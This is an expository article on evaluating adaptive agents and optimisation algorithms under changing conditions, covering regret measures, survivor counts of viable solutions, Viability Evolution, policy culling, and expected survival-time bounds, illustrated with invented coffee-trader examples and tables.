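All these measures except a plain average need the true optimum at every moment. A benchmark's designers know it, but for other problems researchers have to estimate it. *Using Neural Networks and Diversifying Differential Evolution for Dynamic Optimisation* (2020) used the best solutions that a baseline algorithm found in very long searches as its estimate. If those solutions fall short of the true optimum, every agent's error looks smaller than it is.

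### Reading the curve instead of the sum

Agent X is the trader who stays at market 1. Agent Y sells at market 3 for 60 days, the last ten under the tariff, and then moves to market 4. Both need at least $3 a day to cover their costs.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average per day | $6 | $6 |
| Static regret | $0 | $0 |
| Dynamic regret | $300 | $300 |
| Level before the tariff | $10 | $7 |
| Initial drop | $8 | $6 |
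| Recovery time (to $6 a day) | more than 50 days | 10 days |
| Later level | $2 | $6 |
| Total after the tariff | $100 | $250 |
| Days below $3 | 50 | 10 |

The regrets are equal only because the run stops on day 100. X has no regret by day 50 and adds $6 a day from then on. Y has $150 by day 50, adds $70 in the next ten days, and then only $2 a day. By day 150 the totals would be $600 for X and $400 for Y.

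Recovery time depends on the threshold for recovery. Y takes ten days to reach three-quarters of the new best, but it never reaches nine-tenths ($7.20). An evaluator who picks the threshold after seeing the curves can make either agent look good or bad.

The number of days below the limit doesn't determine which trader survives either. If a single day under $3 ends the run, both fail on day 51. Suppose instead each trader pays out its surplus and covers shortfalls from a reserve. X is short by $1 a day for as long as the tariff lasts, and Y by $2 a day for ten days. With a reserve of $30, Y survives and X runs out of money after 30 days. With $15, Y fails first, on its eighth day under the tariff, because its daily shortfall is larger.

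The tariff might also end and the old prices return. X would immediately make $10 a day again, although it has learned nothing. Performance when an old condition returns is informative only for agents that adapted in between. Y's performance would show whether it goes straight back to market 3 or has to find it again.

Run and Ding recommend reporting these parts of the curve together, because each can expose a different weakness. An agent may recover well every time and still have high dynamic regret because it loses a lot after each change. For agents that adapt through stored records, they add a test that puts the agent in the same situation after the change twice, first with only current records and then with those records plus some from before the change. If it earns $7 in the first case and $4 in the second, its sensitivity to stale records is $3. The old records should describe something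 that worked very well before the change, since weak evidence is easy to ignore. In another run, the evaluator removes all records from before the change. If the agent then does much better, it can already act well in the new conditions but has trouble detecting the change or sorting its records.

The way results are summarized across tasks can change which algorithm looks best. Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Space-Sampled Value Decay*, trained agents on physical control tasks in six environments that changed during learning, with ten runs in each. The standard algorithm PPO had the highest average return in three environments and was level with the best in a fourth, but it failed to learn the fifth task and its return dropped sharply in the sixth. Counting first places would favor PPO, but the best average rank went to the paper's own method, which gradually pulls old value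 estimates back to a baseline.

Störck and colleagues plot returns in bins as long as five full episodes and then smooth them further, which makes noisy curves readable but can hide short failures. If an evaluator puts Y's 50 days under the tariff into one bin, the plot shows only the average of $5 a day and not the ten days below the limit. Averaging over several runs has a similar effect when the change comes at a different time in each. The evaluator can prevent this by aligning the runs at the moment of change before averaging.

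### Deviation regret

Dynamic regret works well for bandits because the trader's past choices don't affect today's prices. If the trader's large sales have pushed down the price at market 2, the original price is no longer available, and comparing the trader with a perfect sequence of past choices is a poor measure of how well it is acting now. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, propose a measure for an agent that runs once, without resets, when the evaluator assumes almost nothing about the environment.

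The agent has a learning rule σ, which turns its history so far into a policy. A deviation φ is a systematic change to the policies that the rule picks. "Sell at market 2 whatever the rule says" is one example, and "wherever the rule says market 1, sell at market 2" is another. The regret for not applying the deviation is

ρ(φ) = (1/T) Σₜ ( E[Gₜ | φ(σ), hₜ] − E[Gₜ | σ, hₜ] ),

where Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γ^H rₜ₊H is the discounted reward over the next H steps.

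To calculate it, the evaluator starts from hₜ, the agent's actual history at step t. The first expectation is what the agent would earn from there if the deviation modified its policies, and the second is what it would earn without that change. The evaluator subtracts the second from the first and averages the differences over all T steps. Discounting starts again at each step, so a situation on day 90 counts as much as one on day 10.

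One deviation for agent X is "always sell at market 2". With H set to 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the difference is −$6 on each of the first 50 days and +$6 on each of the next 50, so it averages zero over the 100 days. If the tariff stays, the regret is $3 after 200 days and approaches $6. Bowling and Elelimy call an agent hindsight rational for a set of deviations if its regret for each of them goes to zero. X is not hindsight rational for any set that includes this deviation. To be hindsight rational in an environment that keeps changing, an agent generally has to keep learning.

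Deviation regret measures how much the agent would have gained by acting differently, only in the situations it actually met. If its sales have already depressed the price at market 2, the comparison starts from the depressed price. The alternative, policy regret, compares the agent's results with what would have happened if it had applied the deviation from the start. That would have led it into different situations, and nobody knows what those would have been like.

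The evaluator still has to estimate rewards for actions the agent didn't take. This is possible if the agent chooses with enough randomness. If it sells at market 2 on one day in five, the evaluator can estimate the result of selling there every day by giving those days a weight of 5 and the others a weight of 0. Over five days the weights multiply, so a five-day stretch spent entirely at market 2 gets a weight of 3,125 and happens about once in 3,125 stretches. The estimate is right on average but can be very noisy. The evaluator can't make this estimate for X, because X never leaves market 1.

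Bowling and Elelimy concede that their measure does not rank agents. Two agents in the same environment meet different situations, so the one with lower regret didn't necessarily do better. Bowling and Elelimy think a partial ordering may be possible, and accept that leaderboards may still have to use expected discounted reward.

A trader that goes bankrupt can still meet the standard of average deviation regret approaching zero. Once it has lost its account, it earns nothing and would earn nothing under any deviation, so each later step adds zero regret and the average shrinks as the evaluation continues. Deviation regret measures how well an agent acts in its circumstances, so evaluators need to record separately whether the agent brought itself to ruin.

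### When the objective itself changes

So far the traders' goal has been profit, even when prices changed. An owner might also decide halfway through a run that waste or speed matters more than profit. One way to prepare for this is to score each policy on several objectives, including those it wasn't trained for. Here are invented scores for three traders.

| Policy trained for | Score on profit | Score on low waste | Score on speed |
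|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Low waste | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| Speed | 9 | 4 | 7 |

If the owner of the first trader switches the objective from profit to low waste, that trader scores 3 when 9 is possible. If the owner switches to speed instead, the gap is much smaller, because the first trader scores 5 and the best trader scores 7.

Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, build such a table for a population of rewards and policies. Language models write new reward functions as short programs, and the system trains a policy on each, then tests every policy under every reward. A reward and its policy stay in the population only if that policy scores highest on its own reward and also beats a policy that acts at random. In the table above, the profit pair would drop out because the speed policy earns more profit. Bolouri and colleagues call the remaining pairs survivors, but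 whether a pair remains depends on the other policies in the population. In Mattiussi and Floreano's terms, this is mainly selection, and only the comparison with random action resembles a fixed limit.

The rewards have different scales, so Bolouri and colleagues rescale each column to run from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best. The profit trader's speed score of 5 becomes 0.6. If a very slow trader with a score of −3 joined the population, the same 5 would become 0.8. A rescaled score describes a policy's place in its own population and doesn't apply to a different one.

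The experiment compared the full system, Habitats, with two simpler ones in a card-handling environment and three control tasks, with three runs each. One simpler system modified surviving rewards without a language model planning what the population needed, and the other wrote each new reward independently. In the final populations, the policies' average rescaled scores on their own rewards were 0.85 for Habitats, 0.82 for direct modification and 0.75 for independent writing. Behavioural diversity differed more, at 0.38, 0.22 and 0.16 respectively, but each system's diversity was measured with its own set of rewards, so these figures aren't directly comparable.

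A further test measured whether the evolved policies helped with new goals. Before evolution began, the researchers set aside ten card tasks. They later froze 15 surviving policies from each run and trained a controller to choose among them. After 10,000 episodes of training, the controller with the Habitats policies beat policies trained from scratch for 20,000 episodes in 62 percent of paired comparisons. Controllers with policies from the two simpler systems did so in 53 and 47 percent. This is some evidence that a varied set of policies helps when the goal changes, though it comes from one environment whose rules stayed fixed. The controller also received rewards for the new goal throughout its training, so the test didn't require it to notice a hidden change.

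### What continual-learning benchmarks leave out

Most benchmarks for agents that keep learning present a sequence of separate tasks. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual measures. Suppose an agent scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on three tasks just after learning each one, and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7 on the same tasks at the end. Its average performance is 0.63, the mean of the final scores, and its forgetting is 0.25, the mean of the 0.4 and 0.1 it lost on the first two tasks. Forward transfer compares how quickly the agent learned each task with how quickly an agent trained only on that task learns it. An agent that never learned the first two tasks would have a forgetting score of zero, so the forgetting score means little without the average.

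These measures fit tasks that stay the same while the agent learns them and that the evaluator can bring back later. They fit less well when conditions drift without clear boundaries. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways in which common tests are easier than a continuing deployment. Many signal which task the agent is in or when a new one begins. Developers also often tune an agent's settings on complete runs and then report results for the same kind of run, which gives them information they would not have if the agent ran only once. The paper sets out ten desirable properties, including bounded memory, the ability to keep learning and the handling of delayed consequences. Meinert and colleagues know of no published evaluation that shows all ten in a single agent.

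Resetting the agent between episodes erases the lasting effects of failure, and this is the omission that matters most for viability. A trader that goes bankrupt on day 30 starts the next episode with a full account, just as the robot in Lehman and colleagues' example gets new motors for every training run. The benchmark records the bankruptcy as one poor episode among many. Meinert and colleagues propose a persistent world in which consequences carry over, with a separate score for each ability instead of one total.

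## Counting the distinct solutions that stay within limits

Developers who can't predict the next change in an environment may keep several different solutions ready. They then want to know the survivor count, which is the number of distinct solutions that are still viable after a change.

### From a pile of candidates to a count

The evaluator sets the viability limits, gathers candidate solutions, removes duplicates, applies a change and counts what is still within the limits. Suppose a trading firm has 40 sets of rules on file, and each must keep its balance at $2,000 or more through a 250-day replay of the coffee market. Five are copies of others under different names, and 11 of the remaining 35 fail even in the ordinary market, which leaves 24. The evaluator then raises the exchange's fee and replays the same 250 days. If 9 of the 24 never drop below $2,000, the survivor count is 9.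 In symbols,

survivor count = |{x ∈ u(X) : v₀(x) ∈ V and v₁(x) ∈ V}|,

where X is the collection of candidates, u removes duplicates, V is the set of permitted values, and v₀(x) and v₁(x) are the critical quantities of candidate x before and after the change. The vertical bars stand for the number of members.

The result depends heavily on how tight the limits are. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, trained five policies for a simulated running robot and tested each while a force briefly pushed on one of its joints. They report each policy's return, which is always negative here, with values nearer zero being better. They didn't use a viability limit, but applying three possible limits to their figures gives these counts:

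| Force | Policies at −100 or better | Policies at −500 or better | Policies at −1,000 or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 300 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 500 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 700 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 900 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a force of 500, the same five policies look hopeless, fragile or fairly robust, depending on the column. The evaluator should therefore base the limit on the intended use and fix it before seeing the results. For example, the limit could be the return below which the robot arrives too late to help. If there is no clear number for the intended use, it is better to publish several columns than to pick one.

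In the first column, four policies are within the limit of −100 both without any force and at a force of 100, but only three of them are survivors. Policy 3 misses the limit without force and meets it at 100, while policy 4 does the opposite. Policy 3 also does better at a force of 500 than at 300, which suggests that chance affects these returns. When results vary from run to run, the evaluator needs a rule such as "within the limit in 19 of 20 runs", or the count could change each time someone repeats the test.

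### What makes two solutions distinct

The simplest test of whether two solutions are distinct compares their genotypes, the encoded descriptions that a search program copies and mutates. The test is exact and takes little compute, but it counts trivial variants as separate solutions. For example, a rule that buys coffee below $200 a sack and one that buys below $200.01 have different genotypes but will almost always make the same trades.

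Comparing behaviour avoids this. Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, had a language model write 174 programs for controlling a steel-rolling mill. The programs' text differs, but on the test inputs 92 of them never changed the rolling speed in response to force or temperature. An evaluator interested in how the mill copes with unusual forces would find far fewer than 174 distinct responses among them.

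Comparing behaviour requires choosing which features to record. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) lets the user specify which kinds of variation matter for a task, and lists better adaptation to changed tools and interfaces as a potential benefit. For coffee traders, the features might be the number of trades a month and how long the trader holds its stock. Two traders that match on both would then count as one, even if they sell in different markets and a tariff would ruin only one of them. The features should ideally include whatever the change will affect, but this is hard to ensure without knowing what that will be.

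An evaluator can also group solutions by region of the search space, where a region is a connected area in which every solution meets the limits. Any solution in a region can be turned into any other through small steps that all stay within the limits. Solutions that are close together often share weaknesses, so a single change in the environment can make every solution in a region fail.

### Number, fraction or regions

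Set A has 90 viable solutions, all in one region. Set B has 30, with ten in that same region and ten in each of two others. A change then closes the region the two sets share.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Viable before the change | 90 | 30 |
| Survivor count | 0 | 20 |
| Fraction surviving | 0% | 67% |
| Regions occupied, before and after | 1, then 0 | 3, then 2 |

Before the change, A had three times as many solutions as B, but B's solutions were spread over three times as many regions. The number of regions was the better guide here, but if the change had closed the second region instead, A would have kept all 90 solutions and B would have kept 20.

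Suppose each of the three regions is equally likely to close. A then keeps 90 solutions two times out of three and none otherwise, for an average of 60, while B always keeps 20. A has the higher average count, and both keep two-thirds of their solutions on average. But A has a one in three chance of losing every solution, which matters far more than the average to a user who needs just one that works.

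Counting regions can also mislead. Set C occupies three regions, as B does, but 28 of its 30 solutions are in the first, so only two remain when that region closes. Reporting the count in each region is safest: 90, 0, 0 for A; 10, 10, 10 for B; and 28, 1, 1 for C.

### A search that eliminates instead of ranking

Ordinary evolutionary algorithms are a poor source of candidates for such a count because their populations tend to converge on one kind of solution. In 2003, Mattiussi and Floreano proposed basing the search on elimination, so that a candidate only has to stay within the limits, not outperform the others.

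In the first example, a candidate is a pair of numbers between −2 and 2. Two formulas turn the pair into a cost, which must finish at 0.25 or less, and a gain, which must finish at 0.5 or more. Few random pairs meet both requirements, so the program generates 100 random pairs and sets the first limits wide enough to include them all. At each step, every candidate has three offspring, the program removes candidates that are outside the limits or too old, and the limits move closer to their targets. If more than 1,000 candidates remain, the program removes some at random. The limits reach their targets in seven equal steps, so if the highest initial cost is 1, the cost limit falls by about 0.107 at each step.

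A population can die out under these rules. Mattiussi and Floreano consider this useful, because an algorithm that always returns its best candidates will do so even when none is acceptable. If populations keep dying out, either the limits are unreasonable or the search isn't good enough.

Their second example continues without a target. They measured how fast the final population shrank as each limit tightened, and estimated that lowering the cost limit by about 0.022 or raising the gain limit by about 0.097 would remove a tenth of it. They treat these two changes as equally difficult, so evaluators can compare changes in quantities that have different units. After further tightening, the population had left some parts of the permitted area empty. A survivor count therefore includes only the solutions that a search has found and kept, and there may be many others.

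Maesani, Fernando and Floreano (2014), in *Artificial Evolution by Viability Rather than Competition*, developed the idea into an algorithm that adjusts its own pace:

1. The program generates a random population and sets the limits to include all of it.
2. It tightens all the limits together until at least a chosen fraction of the population is outside them, then removes those individuals.
3. Any viable individual may reproduce by producing a mutated copy. The parent stays, and the copy stays if it is viable too.
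4. The limits stand still until the population has produced at least as many viable individuals as it lost. Then the program tightens them again.
5. The search ends when the limits reach their targets.

Suppose ten candidates have errors of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and the target is an error of 2 or less. The limit starts at 10. If each reduction must remove at least a fifth of the population, the limit drops to 8 and the candidates with errors of 9 and 10 are removed. The limit stays at 8 until two viable offspring have replaced them, however long that takes.

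An individual that stays viable for a long time could fill the population with near-copies of itself. To prevent this, the program groups each member of the first population and its descendants into a family. When it needs a parent, it first draws a family, with a probability inversely proportional to the family's size, and then draws a member of that family at random. If one family has nine members and another has one, the small family gets 90 percent of the draws, instead of the 10 percent it would get without this rule.

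### The 2014 experiment

Maesani and colleagues tested the algorithm on ten functions with a single objective, three mathematical problems with three objectives each, and the design of an electronic filter. Two of the ten functions have a single peak, three have many local peaks but only one area with acceptable solutions, and the other five have several such areas. For the filter, the algorithm had to find two control currents that put three properties of the circuit within their limits.

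The researchers kept the search spaces small enough to check every possible solution. Each of the ten functions has two parameters of 12 bits, which gives about 16.8 million combinations. The filter has two parameters of 10 bits, which gives about a million combinations, of which 296 meet the requirements. Because the researchers knew all the right answers, they could count exactly how many distinct ones each algorithm had found.

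The main baseline was a steady-state genetic algorithm, which replaces individuals one at a time and favors fitter ones as both parents and survivors. For problems with several objectives, it combined them into one weighted sum. The researchers also used NSGA-II, a widely used algorithm that handles several objectives without combining them and has its own mechanism for keeping the population diverse. Each algorithm ran 50 times on each problem it was tested on.

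The researchers took two precautions to make the count fairer. Viability Evolution lets its population grow, while the rival methods have populations of a fixed size, so it could have achieved a higher count simply by storing more solutions. They therefore set the limits so that the number of solutions to be found roughly equalled the rivals' population size, which was 100 for the ten functions and 300 for the other problems. They also gave every acceptable solution the same fitness, so that differences in fitness would not cause the rival methods to discard one in favour of another.

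| Rival | Problems | Viability Evolution found more distinct solutions | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady-state algorithm | Ten functions | 9 | 1 (Ackley) |
| Steady-state algorithm | Three mathematical problems and the filter | 4 | 0 |
| NSGA-II | Three mathematical problems and the filter | 3 | 1 (filter) |
| Steady-state algorithm with fitness sharing | Ten functions | 9 | 1 (Rastrigin) |
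| NSGA-II with an added diversity objective | Ten functions | 10 | 0 |

Fitness sharing, an established way to keep a population diverse, lowers the fitness of individuals that crowd together. On functions with many separate target areas, Viability Evolution reached more of these areas than the steady-state algorithm at every starting population size tested. Although the problems were small, the steady-state algorithm often settled on a local peak and found no acceptable solution.

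Much of Viability Evolution's lead in the table comes from the family rule, which protects small families. When Maesani and colleagues gave the steady-state algorithm the same rule, Viability Evolution found more solutions on only four problems and about as many on the rest. When they removed the rule from Viability Evolution, it did better than the plain steady-state algorithm on four problems and was level on the others. Elimination therefore helps on some problems even without the rule.

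Viability Evolution also needed more evaluations to finish. The other algorithms stopped as soon as their whole population was acceptable, even if it consisted largely of copies, whereas Viability Evolution ran until its limits reached the targets. The counts therefore don't show which algorithm finds more solutions for the same computing effort. On the two functions for which the researchers examined effort, Griewangk and Shubert, Viability Evolution used fewer evaluations per target area found, despite its longer runs.

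### Limits that tighten and environments that change

The final figures count solutions to a static problem, so the experiment doesn't test whether a population survives a changing environment. The program did move the limits during each run, but it moved them toward targets that the researchers had fixed in advance and paused until the population recovered. The functions and the circuit never changed.

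Maesani and colleagues suggest that experimenters could introduce new conditions by adding or deleting limits at any time during a run, but they didn't try it. Maesani (2015) turned to optimisation instead in his thesis, *Viability evolutionary algorithms and applications to neuroscience and biology*. He presents viability algorithms that beat the leading methods on a standard set of constrained problems, and uses one to predict how proteins assemble.

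A fully enumerated problem would be a good place to start such a test, because the evaluator knows how many solutions remain after a change. Suppose a search has found 60 of the filter's 296 valid settings. The evaluator then requires the filter to block unwanted frequencies more strongly, which leaves 200 valid settings, including 30 of the 60 that the search found. A random draw of 60 from the original 296 would contain about 41 still-valid settings on average, so this search had concentrated on settings that the change ruled out. On a problem too large to enumerate, the evaluator would have to estimate this comparison from a random sample of valid solutions.

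### Older ways of collecting variety

Minimal criteria novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley published in 2010, combined a minimum requirement with a search for many solutions before Viability Evolution did. It looks for behaviour unlike any it has found so far and rejects candidates that fall below a fixed threshold. A later version by other researchers moved the threshold during the run. Maesani and colleagues point out that both versions select mainly for novelty and apply the threshold to a single objective. Viability Evolution selects candidates using only the limits, which can apply to any number of objectives.

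Quality-diversity algorithms divide possible behaviours into cells and keep the best solution found in each. For coffee traders, a grid with ten levels of trading frequency and ten of holding time would have 100 cells. The best trader in a cell only had to beat the others in that cell and may still lose money, so the number of filled cells can exceed the number of viable solutions. To count the survivors, an evaluator has to apply the viability limits to each stored solution before and after the change.

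### Culling on unusual cases

Lehman and colleagues propose that developers repeatedly test policies on unusual cases, which people or language models could write, and cull those that do poorly. This requires a varied collection of policies to start from. They suggest building it with SMERL, the method Kumar and colleagues used to train the robot policies in the table of forces above.

SMERL trains all its policies in a single environment and pays them a bonus for behaving recognisably differently. A classifier looks at the robot's state and guesses which policy is in control. The bonus is

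log q(z | s) − log p(z),

where q(z | s) is the probability that the classifier gives to the right policy z in state s, and p(z) is the probability of guessing it by chance. With five policies, p(z) is 0.2. A policy that the classifier identifies with 80 percent confidence earns log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, and one that it can only guess at earns nothing. A policy receives the bonus only while its ordinary return is close to the best known, so it can't earn it by being different and useless.

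When conditions change, the robot tries each policy for one episode and keeps the best one. Kumar and colleagues tested this on three simulated robots facing obstacles, pushes and motor failures. SMERL was at least as robust as a standard algorithm that trained either one policy or five, though all the methods failed most tests under large disturbances. Their theoretical guarantee holds only if the policy that is best after the change was already nearly the best in training and still follows the same path. For example, a small obstacle might make a slightly longer route the shortest one available. Lehman and colleagues have in mind a much broader class of unforeseen changes.

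Kumar and colleagues didn't cull, but their figures can be used for a rough trial. Policy 4 had the second-best return in training but by far the worst at a force of 300. With a limit of −1,000, a cull at that force removes only policy 4. At a force of 500, all four remaining policies are still within the limit, compared with four of the original five. At 700, three of the four are, compared with three of the original five. Culling can't add policies that work, but it raises the fraction of the remaining ones that do, which helps a user who has to pick one without trying them all.

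A cull can also remove the policy that copes best with a disturbance. If the developers had required a return of at least −100 under ordinary conditions, they would have discarded policy 3, the worst of the five in training. Yet policy 3 is the only one whose return stays above −500 at a force of 500. The evidence is limited to five policies and one kind of disturbance, but it illustrates why a varied collection needs a fairly loose first limit.

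Siboni and colleagues' work on steel rolling comes close to testing the proposal, though they don't present it that way. They used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to write and refine controllers on eight practice scenarios. Each controller decides how much to flatten a hot slab on each pass, how long to wait before the next pass and how fast to roll. They then used 81 ordinary cases to choose the best single controller and two teams of four, one from each of two pools. They built each team by starting with the best controller and adding whichever one most improved the results where the existing members did badly. For each new job, a simulator tries all four controllers in a team and keeps the best result.

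Finally, they tested these choices on 42 cases outside the practice range, with thicker slabs, thinner targets and combinations of changes. The best single controller failed to finish 5 cases, while a simple controller written by hand failed on only 2. One team of four failed on 1 case, and the other finished all 42.

In one of its failed runs, the best controller had to roll a 100 mm slab down to 2 mm. When the slab reached 5.400015 mm, the controller needed to remove 3.400015 mm, but it could take off at most 3.4 mm in one pass. It therefore skipped its finishing step and requested a reduction of 0.5 mm. The mill ignores requests below 1 mm, so the slab got no thinner, and the controller repeated the request until time ran out. An automatic prover had established that none of the 174 controllers would ever roll a slab too thin, exceed the permitted reduction or request a negative one. A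 controller that does nothing meets all three requirements, so an evaluator who used them as the only viability limits would have counted this one as a survivor.

The experiment supports keeping a varied collection but provides little evidence about which controllers to discard. Siboni and colleagues chose the teams on ordinary cases and used the unusual ones only as a final test. Performance on ordinary cases also predicted average performance on the unusual ones well, with a rank correlation of 0.94 in the pool of 156 controllers and 0.67 in the pool of 18. Where the correlation is as high as 0.94, a developer could discard the weakest controllers on their ordinary scores alone. However, a high correlation with average performance doesn't rule out individual failures. The best controller stalled in five of the 42 unusual cases, and an average over that many cases can still be high.

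They also excluded five episodes in which controllers crashed with a software error. Excluding them may be reasonable when comparing average rewards, but a survivor count should normally treat a crash as a failure.

Their 42 cases fall into eight families, so they could be used to test Lehman and colleagues' proposal directly. An evaluator could use four of the families to cull the 174 controllers, then count how many of the rest survive the other four. For comparison, the evaluator would select the same number of controllers by their ordinary scores and count how many of those survive the same four families. If the culled group did no better, the unusual cases would have added nothing to the ordinary ones. If the evaluator used the same families for culling and counting, the culled group would be certain to do well, so the result would not test the proposal.

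### Counting failed attempts instead

In *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error*, Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use "survival" for a different count. Their Survival Game is based on an imaginary species whose members enter a room one at a time to answer a question. A wrong answer is fatal, and the species survives if any member answers correctly. The score is the number of failures before the first success, so lower is better.

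Zhan and colleagues classify systems by how quickly the probability of x failures falls as x grows. They compare this decline with a power law, in which the probability is proportional to 1/x^α. If α is 2 or below, the average number of failures is infinite, and they call the system "Limited". Between 2 and 3, the average is finite but the variance is infinite, and they call it "Capable". Above 3, both are finite, and they call it "Autonomous". The vision models they tested on matching images to descriptions had an α of about 1.7 or less. At 1.7, 100 failures are only about 50 times less likely than ten, whereas at 3.5 they would be more than 3,000 times less likely.

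The infinite failure counts are a convention. In one test, a system has to recognise a handwritten digit from 0 to 9, so it can fail at most nine times before it gets the right answer. Zhan and colleagues treat the number of failures as infinite when a system has to try every possibility, on the grounds that this would be impractical in most real tasks.

The researchers counted each answer that a model ranked above the correct one as a failure, instead of having the model make repeated attempts. For text, the correct answer was the next word that a human had written, so an equally good word ranked above it counted as a failure. The researchers assume that the number of failures before one particular answer is proportional to the number before any acceptable answer, and say that they haven't verified this.

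Most of the systems tested were rated Limited, and a model was projected to need 10²⁶ parameters to reach the Autonomous level in general language tasks. The tests used models such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, which are now several generations old. Some newer models work out the rules of unfamiliar ARC games for themselves, which makes the projection look badly wrong.

The Survival Game measures how many times an agent fails before it finds a solution that works, which a survivor count leaves out. If K of N stored solutions are viable after a change, and an agent tries them in random order without repeating any, it fails (N − K)/(K + 1) times on average before it finds a viable one. After the first region closes, the agent fails about 0.5 times on average with set B, where 20 of 30 solutions are viable, and about 9.3 times with set C, where 2 of 30 are. With set A, it fails 90 times and finds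 no viable solution.

In a simulator, nine failures may take only a few seconds. Kumar and colleagues' robot can likewise try all five policies, because a fall in one episode doesn't damage it for the next. But suppose a coffee trader has $5,000, must keep at least $2,000 and loses $500 on each failed attempt. It can afford six failures. With set B it is almost certain to find a working solution in time, but with set C its chance is only about 42 percent, even though two of the solutions in that set would work.

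## Measuring how long a solution stays acceptable

Survival time is the number of changes, or the length of time, until a solution first falls outside its limits. It distinguishes a solution that fails at the next change from one that lasts for years, whereas a survivor count shows only which solutions are still viable after a change.

### Keeping a solution until it fails

For a coffee roasting company, the best oven temperature and roasting time change with every delivery of beans. The company could search for the new optimum each time, which would tend to lower its offline error. But new settings may stop production, spoil a batch or require staff to learn a new routine. Researchers call these expenses the switching cost. In robust optimisation over time, a field that began in 2010, researchers look for solutions that stay good enough through several changes, so that users switch solutions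 less often.

Yazdani, Omidvar and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Optimization Over Time*, classify these problems by what triggers replacing a solution. In the most studied version, the user keeps a solution until its quality drops below a threshold. For example, a base station directing field agents who monitor a crowd moves them only when they are too far from the people they are watching, because they couldn't do their job if it moved them every few seconds. In other problems, the user keeps a solution for a fixed period, as when a company promises customers not to alter an investment plan for a year.

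The user can also weigh each replacement against its cost. Suppose the roaster's present settings earn $45 a day, the new optimum would earn $60, and switching costs $40. The extra $15 a day covers the switching cost on the third day, so the switch is worthwhile only if the new settings stay that much better until then. As the switching cost rises, the best plan shifts from re-optimising after almost every change towards keeping each solution until it becomes unacceptable.

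*A Simple Yet Effective Approach to Robust Optimization Over Time* defines the two usual measures of how a solution will perform in the future. The first is its average quality over a fixed window, and the second is the number of changes in the environment until its quality falls to a threshold. The following example uses two invented roasting settings and a quality threshold of 40.

| Setting | Now | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | Average quality | Survival time |
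|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70 | 65 | 35 | 60 | 60 | 58 | 2 |
| Q | 46 | 45 | 47 | 44 | 48 | 46 | more than 4 |

P has the better average, but Q lasts longer. The average suits a roaster whose good months can pay for the bad ones, while survival time suits one whose customers would leave after a single bad batch. A survival time of 2 here means that the solution became unacceptable at the second change, so the lowest possible value is 1.

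Most studies in this field report the average survival time. Yazdani and colleagues consider that measure flawed and suggest that a new one could include the number of replacements, or a penalty for replacing solutions after successive changes. For example, if one roaster's settings last 4, 4 and 4 months and another's last 1, 1 and 10, both average four months, but the second roaster has to retrain its staff two months in a row.

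### A lower bound on expected survival

Most research on survival time has been about finding solutions that last. *Expected Survival-Time Bounds for Robust Optimization Over Time Under Isotropic Gaussian Dynamics* (Novoa-Hernández, 2026) is about how long a given solution can be expected to last once it is in use.

In this model, a solution has d adjustable settings, so the solution and the optimum are both points in d dimensions. At each change, the optimum moves along every dimension by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The solution stays where it is. It remains acceptable as long as its distance from the optimum is at most δ, the tolerance. That distance starts at ε₀.

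The derivation follows the squared distance. Suppose the solution is y away from the optimum along one dimension, and the optimum then moves by ξ. The squared distance becomes

(y − ξ)² = y² − 2yξ + ξ².

The middle term averages zero, because ξ is as likely to be positive as negative, and ξ² averages σ². So in d dimensions, each change adds dσ² to the squared distance on average, wherever the solution is.

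Subtracting dσ² for every change so far leaves a quantity that tends neither to rise nor to fall, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Whatever rule the gambler uses for quitting, the average amount at that moment equals the starting stake, under conditions that Novoa-Hernández shows to hold here. If τ is the survival time and D the squared distance at the moment of failure, then

E[D] − dσ² · E[τ] = ε₀².

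A solution fails only when its squared distance exceeds δ², so E[D] is more than δ². Rearranging gives the bound:

E[τ] ≥ max(1, (δ² − ε₀²)/(dσ²)).

With δ = 1, ε₀ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, the numerator is 0.75. For two settings the denominator is 0.02, so the solution stays acceptable for at least 37.5 changes on average. For 20 settings the denominator is 0.2, and this lower bound falls to 3.75 changes.

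Better optimisation has a limited effect. Starting exactly at the optimum raises the two-dimensional bound only from 37.5 to 50, while halving σ raises it to 150. The roaster controls only ε₀, since its customers set the tolerance and σ depends on the beans.

### The upper bound and the simulations

For the upper bound, Novoa-Hernández divides time into blocks of equal length. A solution that survives a block must be within the tolerance at the end of it. The chance of this is easy to calculate and is highest for a solution that starts the block at the optimum. Using that highest chance for every later block gives an upper bound on the expected survival time. Novoa-Hernández repeats the calculation with different block lengths to find the smallest upper bound.

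With 100 dimensions, the best block is a single change. A solution that starts at 0.5 has about a 7 percent chance of being acceptable after the first change. If it is, its chance of surviving each further change is at most 52 percent, so it lasts an average of at most 1/(1 − 0.52), or about 2.1, more changes. The upper bound is therefore about 1 + 0.07 × 2.1, or 1.14.

Novoa-Hernández simulated 120 combinations of volatility, starting error and dimension, with 30,000 runs of each. These are the results for a starting error of 0.5 and a σ of 0.1:

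| Dimensions | Lower bound | Simulated average | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.5 | 43.6 | 123.6 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 9.0 | 17.2 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.07 | 1.14 |

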